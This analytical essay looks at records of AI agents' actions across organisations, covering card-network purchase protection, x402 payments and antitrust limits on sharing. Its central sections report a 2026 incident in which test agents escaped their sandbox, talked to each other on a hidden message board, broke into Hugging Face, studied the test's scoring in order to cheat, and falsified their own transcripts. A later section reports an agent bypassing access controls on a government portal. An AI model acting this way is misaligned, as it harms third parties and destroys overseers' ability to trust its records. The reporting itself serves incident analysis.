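American Express announced its Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026. Its web page, American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, described the cover in May as something it would provide "in the future" and promised full terms later. The summary terms set these conditions:

- American Express itself issued the card, and it is a US credit card.
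- The operator has registered the agent and uses American Express's developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the purchase intent, a record of the request that the cardholder approved.
- The purchase departs from that intent.
- The cardholder has first tried to return the goods, where that is possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges. It may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" of something. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that a customer who asked for green shoes and received a non-refundable red pair would not bear the cost. According to Mușat, merchants would also be protected from a chargeback when the agent was at fault.

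To decide such claims, American Express needs more information than a card payment normally includes. Gebb says the company will give each agent an identifier, record which cardholders have enrolled with each agent, and receive each purchase intent. Merchants can choose to send the contents of the basket too. A claims handler can then compare the intent with the basket and see that the customer asked for green but the agent bought red.

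American Express is well placed to join these records because it often acts as the network, the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank in the same purchase. Visa and Mastercard connect separate banks. American Express says its position lets it see transaction data across the whole chain, according to eCommerceNews Australia.

The scheme gives agent operators a reason to send data to American Express, because their customers lose the protection if they don't. American Express isn't a neutral party, because it plans to release its own agent and, according to Gebb, will use enrolment records to make personalised offers to cardholders. It nevertheless lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as supporting partners, along with merchants such as Delta and Hilton, though being listed doesn't prove that a company has sent any data. As of May, American Express had not finished the specifications for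 registering agents or sharing baskets, so there was no evidence yet of how many merchants would take part.

A claim for the $118 shoe would be difficult. If the recorded intent was "a running shoe under $120", the purchase matches it, and on a plain reading of the terms there is no error to cover. The shopper would have a stronger claim if they had asked for green.

Mușat reports that American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud and not as an agent's error. Prompt injection does not appear in the summary terms, and an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction, like the one in the planted review, could fit either description. The classification could decide who pays, since merchants often bear the cost of fraudulent online purchases under ordinary card rules. Payment records alone could not show which description is right, because they would not contain the hidden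 instruction.

### One rate for careful and careless agents

American Express has not published a price for the protection. Suppose a network charged operators for it at the same rate for every agent. A careful agent and a careless one each make 1,000 purchases of $100. The careful agent gets 2 wrong, the careless agent gets 20 wrong, and none of the goods can be returned. The mistakes cost $200 and $2,000, so to cover them the network has to collect $2,200 from 2,000 purchases, or $1.10 each.

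| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchases per 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Cost of mistakes per purchase | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Common rate per purchase | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Result | Pays $0.90 too much | Pays $0.90 too little |

The careful agent's operator could save money by leaving the scheme and refunding its own customers. Only the careless agent would then remain, and the rate would have to rise to $2.00. Economists call this adverse selection. A network that offered the cover for free would avoid the problem, but it would pay for the careless agent's mistakes, and that agent's operator would have less reason to reduce them. American Express reserves the right to suspend or limit agents' purchases, which would let it deal with the worst cases.

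Pico concludes that an insurer needs a record of the agent's behaviour elsewhere, but in this example the network could soon build a good enough record of its own. The careless agent has about a 13% chance of completing its first 100 purchases without a mistake, compared with 82% for the careful one. By 500 purchases, the careless agent's chance of a clean record is less than 1 in 10,000. A popular agent could quickly make that many purchases on one network's cards.

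An outside history would be worth more when an agent has just registered on the network, or when the difference between agents is small. The network would need far longer, for example, to tell an agent with 2 mistakes per 1,000 purchases from one with 3. A new model could make an agent's old record misleading, whether the record came from the network or from outside. The network would count only the mistakes that cardholders noticed and reported.

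### Payments that anyone can read

Agents can also pay without a card network, for example through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its name comes from 402, the web's status code for "payment required". An agent asks a server for something, such as a page of market data, and the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment, usually in a digital currency designed to hold the value of a dollar, and repeats its request. The server, or a service working for it, checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep.

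On a public blockchain, anyone can read the sender's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the time. A researcher can add up an address's payments to every seller on that blockchain without companies agreeing to pool their data or a neutral party holding it. For payments alone, this already provides the record across organisations that AgentLair says is missing.

The totals are easy to inflate, though. Suppose one person controls two addresses and sends the same dollar back and forth 1,000 times. The ledger shows 1,000 payments totaling $1,000, but nobody has bought anything, and the person has paid only the transaction fees. Someone might do this to make a new service look busy or to raise the price of a related cryptocurrency. Analysts can exclude circular payments, but the owner can add more addresses and vary the amounts. Genuine payments can also look fake, since real agents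 may make thousands of tiny, identical payments for data. Any estimate of genuine trade therefore depends heavily on which payments the analyst excludes.

An address is also a weak form of identity. Anyone can create one for free without giving a name, so the operator of a careless agent can abandon an address with a bad record and create another. A company might pay for thousands of users from a single address, or give one agent a hundred addresses. An owner can also sell the private key that controls an address, along with the address's good history. Pico's experienced agent, with 100,000 clean transactions, would be easy to imitate on a public ledger. It would be harder to imitate with cards, because a bank has checked the cardholder's identity and, in Visa's scheme, Visa has vetted the agent's operator.

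The ledger also doesn't show whether the buyer was satisfied. A payment for useless data looks the same as a payment for good data, and because x402 has no chargebacks of its own, there are no disputes to count.

The card companies' and Google's schemes could supply some of the missing information. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away, so a signed mandate can accompany an x402 payment. Visa says it is working with Coinbase to make the Trusted Agent Protocol compatible with x402. But connecting addresses to real people or companies would raise the surveillance problem that worried Chan and colleagues, because anyone who knew whose address it was could see every payment ever made from it.

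### The card record of the shoe purchase

In the simplest case, the shopper's bank would record a $118 payment to a shoe seller, with the date and an approval. The bank would not know which shoes were bought, and if the agent had used a card saved on the merchant's site, the bank would not know that an agent had bought them.

If the agent had its own token, the network would also know which company's agent had paid. A token for one card and one agent would separate this shopper's purchases from those of the operator's other customers, which Cloudflare would have trouble doing with signed requests. If the shopper had used the same card for all 500 earlier orders, the network could list them and check whether the shopper had disputed any, and the 501st payment would fit their pattern. No other company in the chain would probably have such a complete history of this agent's purchases.

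With AP2, the payment mandate would record the $120 limit, the merchant's checkout mandate would record the shoe, and a matching identifier would prove that the two mandates belonged together. This evidence might hurt the shopper's case, because it would show that the agent had stayed within limits the shopper had signed, and the merchant could use it to contest a chargeback.

The network would be more likely to notice the trap if the same review had misled hundreds of agents. It might see an unusual number of disputes against one merchant, most of them over purchases made with agents' tokens. It could then warn the merchant or decline further payments, but someone would still have to look at the product page to find the review.

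## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: joining records after the event

The wrong shoe example is invented, but in July 2026 two companies had to piece together a real incident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found that agents had broken into its systems but did not know whose they were. OpenAI had the agents' traces but did not know that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The companies investigated separately until 20 July, when a few matching details showed that it was the same incident.

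OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into some of the systems behind Hugging Face's live service.

### Who knew what, and from which records

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew or did | Records they relied on |
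|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI traces suspicious network activity to agents taking ExploitGym and lets the test continue | An alert from its security monitoring |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server that supplies software packages. It takes the server offline, and hacking tests resume on 7 July | A second alert, and changes the agents had made to the server |
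| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts off their access | Hugging Face's security logs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent system attacked it, but can't name the model or the operator | Its own logs and a log of the attacker's actions |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face's announcement |
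| 19 July | OpenAI detects agents misusing its own internal systems and sees no link to Hugging Face | A third alert |
| 20 July | The two companies find that their cases match, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | Two credentials, a server name and an outside account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs | OpenAI's traces and the messages its agents exchanged |

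OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's August report is 37 pages long and the independent report from the same month is 91.

OpenAI was asking as a possible victim when it first contacted Hugging Face. The published accounts differ by one day on the date of that contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk OpenAI gave in early August, lists it under 16 July. OpenAI's later report says 17 July.

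### Four and a half days or two and a half

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over nearly four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July.

These dates are consistent because the two accounts start from different events. Hugging Face's account starts with the first action it could recover from an outside machine the agents used as a base. According to OpenAI, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last recovered action came a little under two and a half days later, which agrees with the time inside Hugging Face given in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

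noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. More than a quarter of the total, 4,914 actions, came before 11 July, the day the agents entered the production systems. Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have shown most of that earlier activity. The company knows about it because its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while trying to stop the intrusion.

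### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the attack by correlating signals from its security systems, using a language model to help separate real warnings from routine noise. This was difficult even within one company. Most of the agents' actions failed, and the few that succeeded were hidden among thousands of weak signals across several systems, according to a passage from Hugging Face's later timeline that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

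Hugging Face combined its platform logs with the logs from the outside machine to work out which of its systems the agents had reached, which credentials they had taken and which data they had read. The only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym.

On 16 July, however, Hugging Face still did not know which model had driven the attack. It considered both a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, there might be no model provider with a log for investigators to search.

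Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safety filters at the providers, which it does not name, blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. At least one provider had therefore received evidence from the attack before anyone had identified the attacker, and its filter treated the evidence as possible misuse.

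### What OpenAI's traces added

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July.

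OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The 70,000 messages passed between agents inside OpenAI, while the 17,600 actions are those Hugging Face could recover from outside. Hugging Face's timeline usually calls the attacker "the agent", in the singular. Hugging Face could tell from its records what the attacker did, but not reliably how many agents were involved.

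The traces also included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which led to a different account of the motive. Hugging Face had reasonably inferred from the datasets the agents opened that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the test's scoring software worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted a way to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so access to the traces did not fully settle the question.

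The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done, and none gave a time for each action. OpenAI said it could not recover those times within the limits of the investigation, so the investigators estimated them. Matching a particular step in OpenAI's traces to an entry in Hugging Face's logs would require those times.

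Some transcripts were also wrong. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which the agent had made the record differ from what it had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs.

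*Notarized Agents* warns about this weakness in records that an agent's own software writes. Hugging Face's logs offer a check because another company kept them, but only a partial one, because the agents had also gained a high level of access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

### The companies in between

The agents used other companies' services on the way. They operated from a publicly accessible application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. They also stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1.

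Modal and Organization 1 would probably have seen very little that identified an attack on Hugging Face. Modal could have seen a customer's program running and sending traffic, which is normal use of its service. Organization 1 could have seen someone add files to an account between 9 and 13 July with a valid credential that had leaked earlier. Modal has told OpenAI that its platform was not compromised. In the published accounts, neither company raised the alarm.

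Yet the logs from the machine at Modal let Hugging Face reconstruct the agents' actions, and the files in the Organization 1 account led OpenAI to Hugging Face. Modal and the provider of the Organization 1 account had little reason to look through this material themselves, and both might have been reluctant to search a customer's files without a specific complaint.

JFrog, which makes the software for the package server that the agents misused, had even less information. OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog would have had no record of the agents' activity. It learned of the first flaw when OpenAI reported it on 6 July.

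### How the cases matched

OpenAI's report describes how the investigation reached Hugging Face:

1. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were misusing its internal systems during an ExploitGym run.
2. The responders traced a file from an earlier run to the account at Organization 1.
3. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files in that account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them.
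4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in.
5. It added that the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

A credential is a good shared identifier because it is usually a long, random string that two unrelated records would not contain by chance. But two separate intruders can find the same leaked credential, and on 10 July OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI says only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. The server name was stronger evidence because it pointed to OpenAI's own equipment, and the account was a third detail that the two cases shared.

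These identifiers were not created for matching records, and nobody compared them until 20 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI asked only whether its data was safe. If Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the server name by then, the two companies together had enough information to make the connection.

The method in *Who Owns This Agent?* might have worked faster. Hugging Face could have taken distinctive text from the thousands of actions it had recorded and asked several model providers to search their logs for it. OpenAI would have found a match only if it had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' calls. The method would have failed if the attacker had been using a downloaded model.

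The broken attribution chain, as Reid and colleagues call it, therefore lasted about a week after the attack ended. The companies repaired it directly within a day of OpenAI finding the credentials, without a neutral party to hold their records. This doesn't prove that competitors in general would cooperate, because Hugging Face mostly hosts other developers' models and so is not a close rival of OpenAI, and both companies urgently needed an answer.

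The outside investigators were closer to a neutral party, but their job was to examine one company's records so that the public would not have to rely on its account alone. OpenAI kept the raw material on its premises and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model.

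### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent retrieved non-public files from an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The files contained aggregate health statistics and no patient records. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the retrieval. According to the *AI Security Incident Tracker*, run by the security vendor PointGuard AI, the agent bypassed access controls and the government was considering legal options.

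The 84 days include two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover its agent's access, depending on when in August it did so. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government.

The portal's operator would normally have had its own log of the requests. As with Comet's visits to Amazon, a server log shows that someone fetched a file but may not show that an agent did it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the damage and announced it within days, which gave OpenAI's investigators something to match against their own records, whereas in the Medicare case the first sign came from OpenAI's side.

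OpenAI was by then searching its older records much more thoroughly. Its August report describes reviews of millions of task attempts by models in past training and evaluation runs, looking for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident. The reviews found earlier cases of agents leaving messages for each other and probing the systems around them. OpenAI already had the records of these cases but had not previously searched them for this behaviour in the same way.

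Wijk and colleagues estimate that their search used about $400,000 of model time in six days. OpenAI did not charge them for it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material and then checked parts of its work by hand. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

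### What OpenAI disclosed, and how quickly

The Hugging Face incident became public quickly compared with the Medicare case. Hugging Face announced the attack five days after the agents entered its production systems, and OpenAI admitted its part five days after that. But OpenAI named only one of the two models involved. The other, which ran most of the agents, is known publicly as an "internal-only research model". An insurer could not tell from the report whether a customer's agent used a related model.

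### Which delays pooling would have shortened

| Delay | Length | Main cause | Would pooling have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's first alert to the shutdown of ExploitGym | 27 June to 19 July, with a short pause in early July | OpenAI had the records but misjudged them | Probably not |
| From the end of the attack to the match | 13 to 20 July | Each company had only part of the record | Yes, by up to a week |
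| From the Medicare access to its discovery | 18 June to August | OpenAI had not recognised the access in its records | Only if someone had searched the pooled data for it |
| From the Medicare discovery to the notice | August to 10 September | OpenAI had not yet disclosed what it knew | No |

Only the delay from 13 to 20 July came mainly from different parties holding the records. Some information was missing altogether, such as the times of individual actions and the parts of transcripts that the agents' systems had lost. Those gaps made the events harder to reconstruct, but they do not explain why OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with Hugging Face, or until September to notify Australia.

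The first delay did the most harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June the responders had correctly identified the test and had seen that agents were exchanging messages through the package server, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the second alert, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, and hacking tests resumed two days later, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate concerns records that OpenAI already had.

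Pooling records would have been most useful in the week after the attack, mainly to OpenAI. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and a match on the 13th or even the 16th would have given the company several days to stop them. Pooling could not have protected Hugging Face, which had already cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a commentator on the case.

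But the pool would have needed the right data. A service like AgentLair's relies on agents that report their own actions, and a company running an internal hacking test has no obvious reason to enrol its agents with a service that rates commercial ones. OpenAI would also have had to contribute traces of unreleased models, which are among its most closely guarded records. A narrower shared list would have been enough here. Companies would add hashes of stolen credentials and the names of suspicious servers, and each could check for matches without opening its logs. Hugging Face could have listed the two credentials as soon as it replaced them. But OpenAI did not find its copies until 20 July, so the list would have saved time only if OpenAI had searched its files sooner.

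In the Medicare portal case, a deadline for notifying the victim would remedy the second delay. A company that discovers such access can already tell the victim directly, and it can also withhold the news from a pool. It may have reasons to wait, such as confirming the facts or limiting its legal exposure. After the Hugging Face attack, Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Antitrust law may also limit what rival AI companies can tell each other, but it is hard to see how it would stop OpenAI from telling a government that one of its agents had taken files from a government website.

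## Antitrust law and information sharing between AI companies

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the largest rivals in AI, were sharing information about suspicious customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were doing so through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect attempts to copy their models. The arrangement tests the claim that competitors will not share their records with each other.

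The copying works by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The three companies object to outsiders distilling their models without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

### One copier, several providers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. An agent that calls its model at every step could make that many in ordinary use, so a typical account might not have stood out by volume.

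VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, a second-hand summary, attributes about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts mixed this traffic with legitimate requests. Anthropic reportedly traced them through related IP addresses, payment patterns and details that pointed to particular researchers.

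Anthropic could look for connections only among its own customers' accounts. Suppose someone trying to copy the companies' models opens 100 accounts each at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and runs all 300 through the same proxy service, which hides where the traffic comes from. If Anthropic identifies its 100 and describes the pattern to the others, they can search their own logs for it. Otherwise each company has to discover the pattern itself, and the copier can keep using the other two after one blocks its accounts.

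According to Just Security's August 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considers it useful to share account details, the networks accounts connect from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Sharing these does not require a company to hand over its customers' conversations.

The exchange seems to have been limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that, because of antitrust law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg report, also describes the companies as unsure how much they may legally share.

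The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No startups or smaller developers belong, and neither does SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, so a copier blocked by every member could try one of those companies next. Card networks aren't members either, although Visa might be able to see that one card had paid for accounts at three model providers.

### How US law treats an exchange

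Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to fix prices is illegal *per se*, meaning that courts will not consider justifications for it. But courts judge an exchange of information by its likely effects because, as the Supreme Court noted in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), even an exchange of prices can make a market more competitive.

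Courts judge information exchanges between competitors under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the exchange harmed competition, for example by keeping prices up. The companies can then show that it also helped competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can argue that they could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement on prices, which is one reason lawyers worry about meetings between competitors.

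In antitrust cases, courts count only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. AI companies therefore can't rely on safety alone to justify an information exchange that harms competition, and they are much better off with one that does it little harm.

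The harm an information exchange is likely to do depends partly on how old the data is, how detailed it is and who can see it. The federal appeals court in New York considered all three factors in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data.

- **Age.** A competitor can use this month's price to plan its next offer, whereas a price from three years ago is of little help.
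- **Detail.** An average across ten companies conceals what any one of them charged. A figure for a single company or customer does not.
- **Audience.** If buyers can see the data too, they can use it to find a better deal. Data that only the sellers receive helps them avoid undercutting one another.

In 1996, the federal agencies set numerical limits for some of these factors in a safety zone for hospitals and doctors. They would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, no provider accounted for more than 25% of any statistic, and recipients could not work out any one provider's figures. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, so companies can no longer rely on it, but it still shows what regulators once considered safe.

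### A signature and a price

Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a group of accounts signed up within an hour of each other, connected through a particular proxy service and sent prompts with certain hashes. OpenAI finds 40 matching accounts in its logs, investigates them and closes 35. The exchange carries little antitrust risk, even though the data is recent, detailed and shared only between sellers, because OpenAI learns how someone copying a model operates and nothing about Anthropic's prices or plans. The data also has to be recent to be useful, since the copier can change proxies or reword the prompts.

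The second message concerns a hotel group that buys 20 billion tokens a month from Anthropic at $7 per million. Suppose OpenAI could profitably charge $5 and, without knowing Anthropic's price, would offer $5 to be confident of winning the contract. If Anthropic reveals its price, OpenAI can offer $6.90 and still win. The hotel group then pays $1.90 more per million tokens than it would have, or $38,000 more a month. Anthropic loses this customer, but if OpenAI shares its own prices in return, both companies can charge more over time.

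The Supreme Court considered a similar practice in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). Makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. They had not agreed on what to charge, but the Court found that the exchange kept prices stable and violated the Sherman Act.

The first message would be riskier if Anthropic included each account's spending, because some of the accounts might belong to genuine customers. It would also be riskier if the companies all agreed to close any account that one of them reported. A joint refusal to serve a customer can be an illegal boycott, and a developer reported by mistake could lose access to most of the leading models at once. It is safer for each company to investigate and decide for itself.

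The antitrust risk of sharing agents' records could depend on what the records reveal. If a model provider discovered that a hidden instruction in a planted review had steered an agent to a $118 shoe, it could send other providers the page's address and a hash of the instruction. Sharing the agent's full history across several model providers would probably carry more risk, because it would reveal which business used which model, how often and for what, which is valuable to a competing salesperson.

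Giving the history to a neutral party would help only if competitors could not learn each other's commercial information from what that party returned. RealPage sells software that recommends rents and is not a competing landlord, but the Department of Justice (DOJ) sued it over its use of landlords' nonpublic data. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the DOJ proposed another settlement in that case, and that a federal appeals court revived a separate case about shared pricing software. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to have an outsider combine the data, but the outsider's neutrality does not by itself make the arrangement legal.

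It also weakens AgentLair's claim that antitrust law would stop Microsoft from building a record of agents across organisations. Comparing its own customers' logs would not in itself be an exchange between competitors, though the separate rules on monopolies might still apply.

### Does uncertainty stop useful sharing?

The Just Security article argues that companies avoid sharing information even when doing so is probably legal, because their lawyers can't be sure. Suppose a researcher at one company finds a weakness that probably affects a competitor's model too. Before calling anyone there, the researcher has to ask a lawyer, whose answer depends on the details, and a busy researcher may give up. The lawyer has good reason to be cautious, because a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses.

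The government offers several ways to reduce this risk, which the article considers badly suited to AI:

- A company can describe a plan to the DOJ or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and ask whether the agency would challenge it. The DOJ's answer is a business review letter, and the FTC's is an advisory opinion. Either often takes months.
- Companies can notify the government of a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This generally suits formal contracts, which researchers who need to talk this week don't have.
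- Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the two agencies had published in 2000. The agencies withdrew them without a replacement.

Approval that takes months comes too late for a single warning. VPN Central reports that MiniMax redirected its campaign to new versions of Claude within 24 hours. But the Forum could have sought approval once for a standing channel, with a fixed list of permitted data, and then used it repeatedly. The Forum has existed since 2023, and American companies have worried about distillation by DeepSeek since early 2025. The slow procedures better explain why a researcher can't get an answer within days than why the Forum still lacked clear permission three years after it began.

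The loss of the 2000 guidelines may also matter less than it seems. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the guidelines gave companies a safety zone if the participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market. The Forum's members almost certainly have more than that in advanced models, though their lawyers could still have used the guidelines to see how the agencies weighed benefits against harm.

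The article's solution is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill that two senators and two representatives introduced in July 2026. It would protect companies that share information about six kinds of risk, including theft of models by China and three other countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. It would also protect companies that jointly delay releasing models, if they tell the DOJ first. A company relying on the law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

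The article is not an impartial source, since its writers drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The bill would do little to help companies share ordinary records of agents. For example, a shared list of agents that had bought the wrong shoes would not address any of the six risks, and a company that used the list to set insurance rates would not meet the requirement to act only for security reasons.

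### Cybersecurity as a precedent

The government dealt with this problem in 2014, when the DOJ and FTC found that lawyers were advising companies not to share information about cyberattacks with competitors. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as covering technical information, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, output, customers or business plans. Of the two messages above, one contains technical information and the other contains commercial information.

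A statement by federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, although a court may find it persuasive. Congress therefore provided in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that private companies do not violate antitrust law when they share signs of a cyber threat, or help each other stop one, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

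| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2000 guidelines on collaboration | Withdrawn in December 2024 |
| 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Apparently still in effect |
| 2015 Act | In force, but due to expire on 11 December |
| 2026 bill on AI security | A proposal |

In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, treated the 2014 statement as current guidance and said the administration was considering an update to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A DOJ memo on AI issued on 3 December does not seem to be that update. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes advice on companies' internal controls and on how prosecutors will judge them, and does not mention sharing between competitors.

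The 2015 Act first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says applied retroactively. The latest extension runs to 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would keep the Act until 2035, but in November the Senate had yet to begin debating its own version. One obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who wants a long-term renewal to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*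 (2026).

The Act was in force that July and would probably have covered the most useful exchange in the Hugging Face case, because stolen credentials and the name of a server used in a break-in are ordinary signs of a cyberattack. Antitrust law therefore probably does not explain why it took a week to connect the two investigations.

Distillation is less certain to qualify as a cyber threat under the Act. The copier uses the model as any customer would, but under false pretences and for a forbidden purpose. The Act's definition excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. That exclusion may not apply to a business account, and fraud or a hidden network of proxies goes beyond a breach of terms, but a cautious lawyer could still doubt that the Act applies. The Just Security article concludes that the Act does not cover the new risks.

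### The case against an exemption

Critics say companies may cite antitrust law to avoid sharing information they don't want to share anyway. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could work together on safety. A few days later, Woodward said that any leading AI company with a concern could meet with his department, and that none had asked to. At about the same time, OpenAI's head of global policy said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

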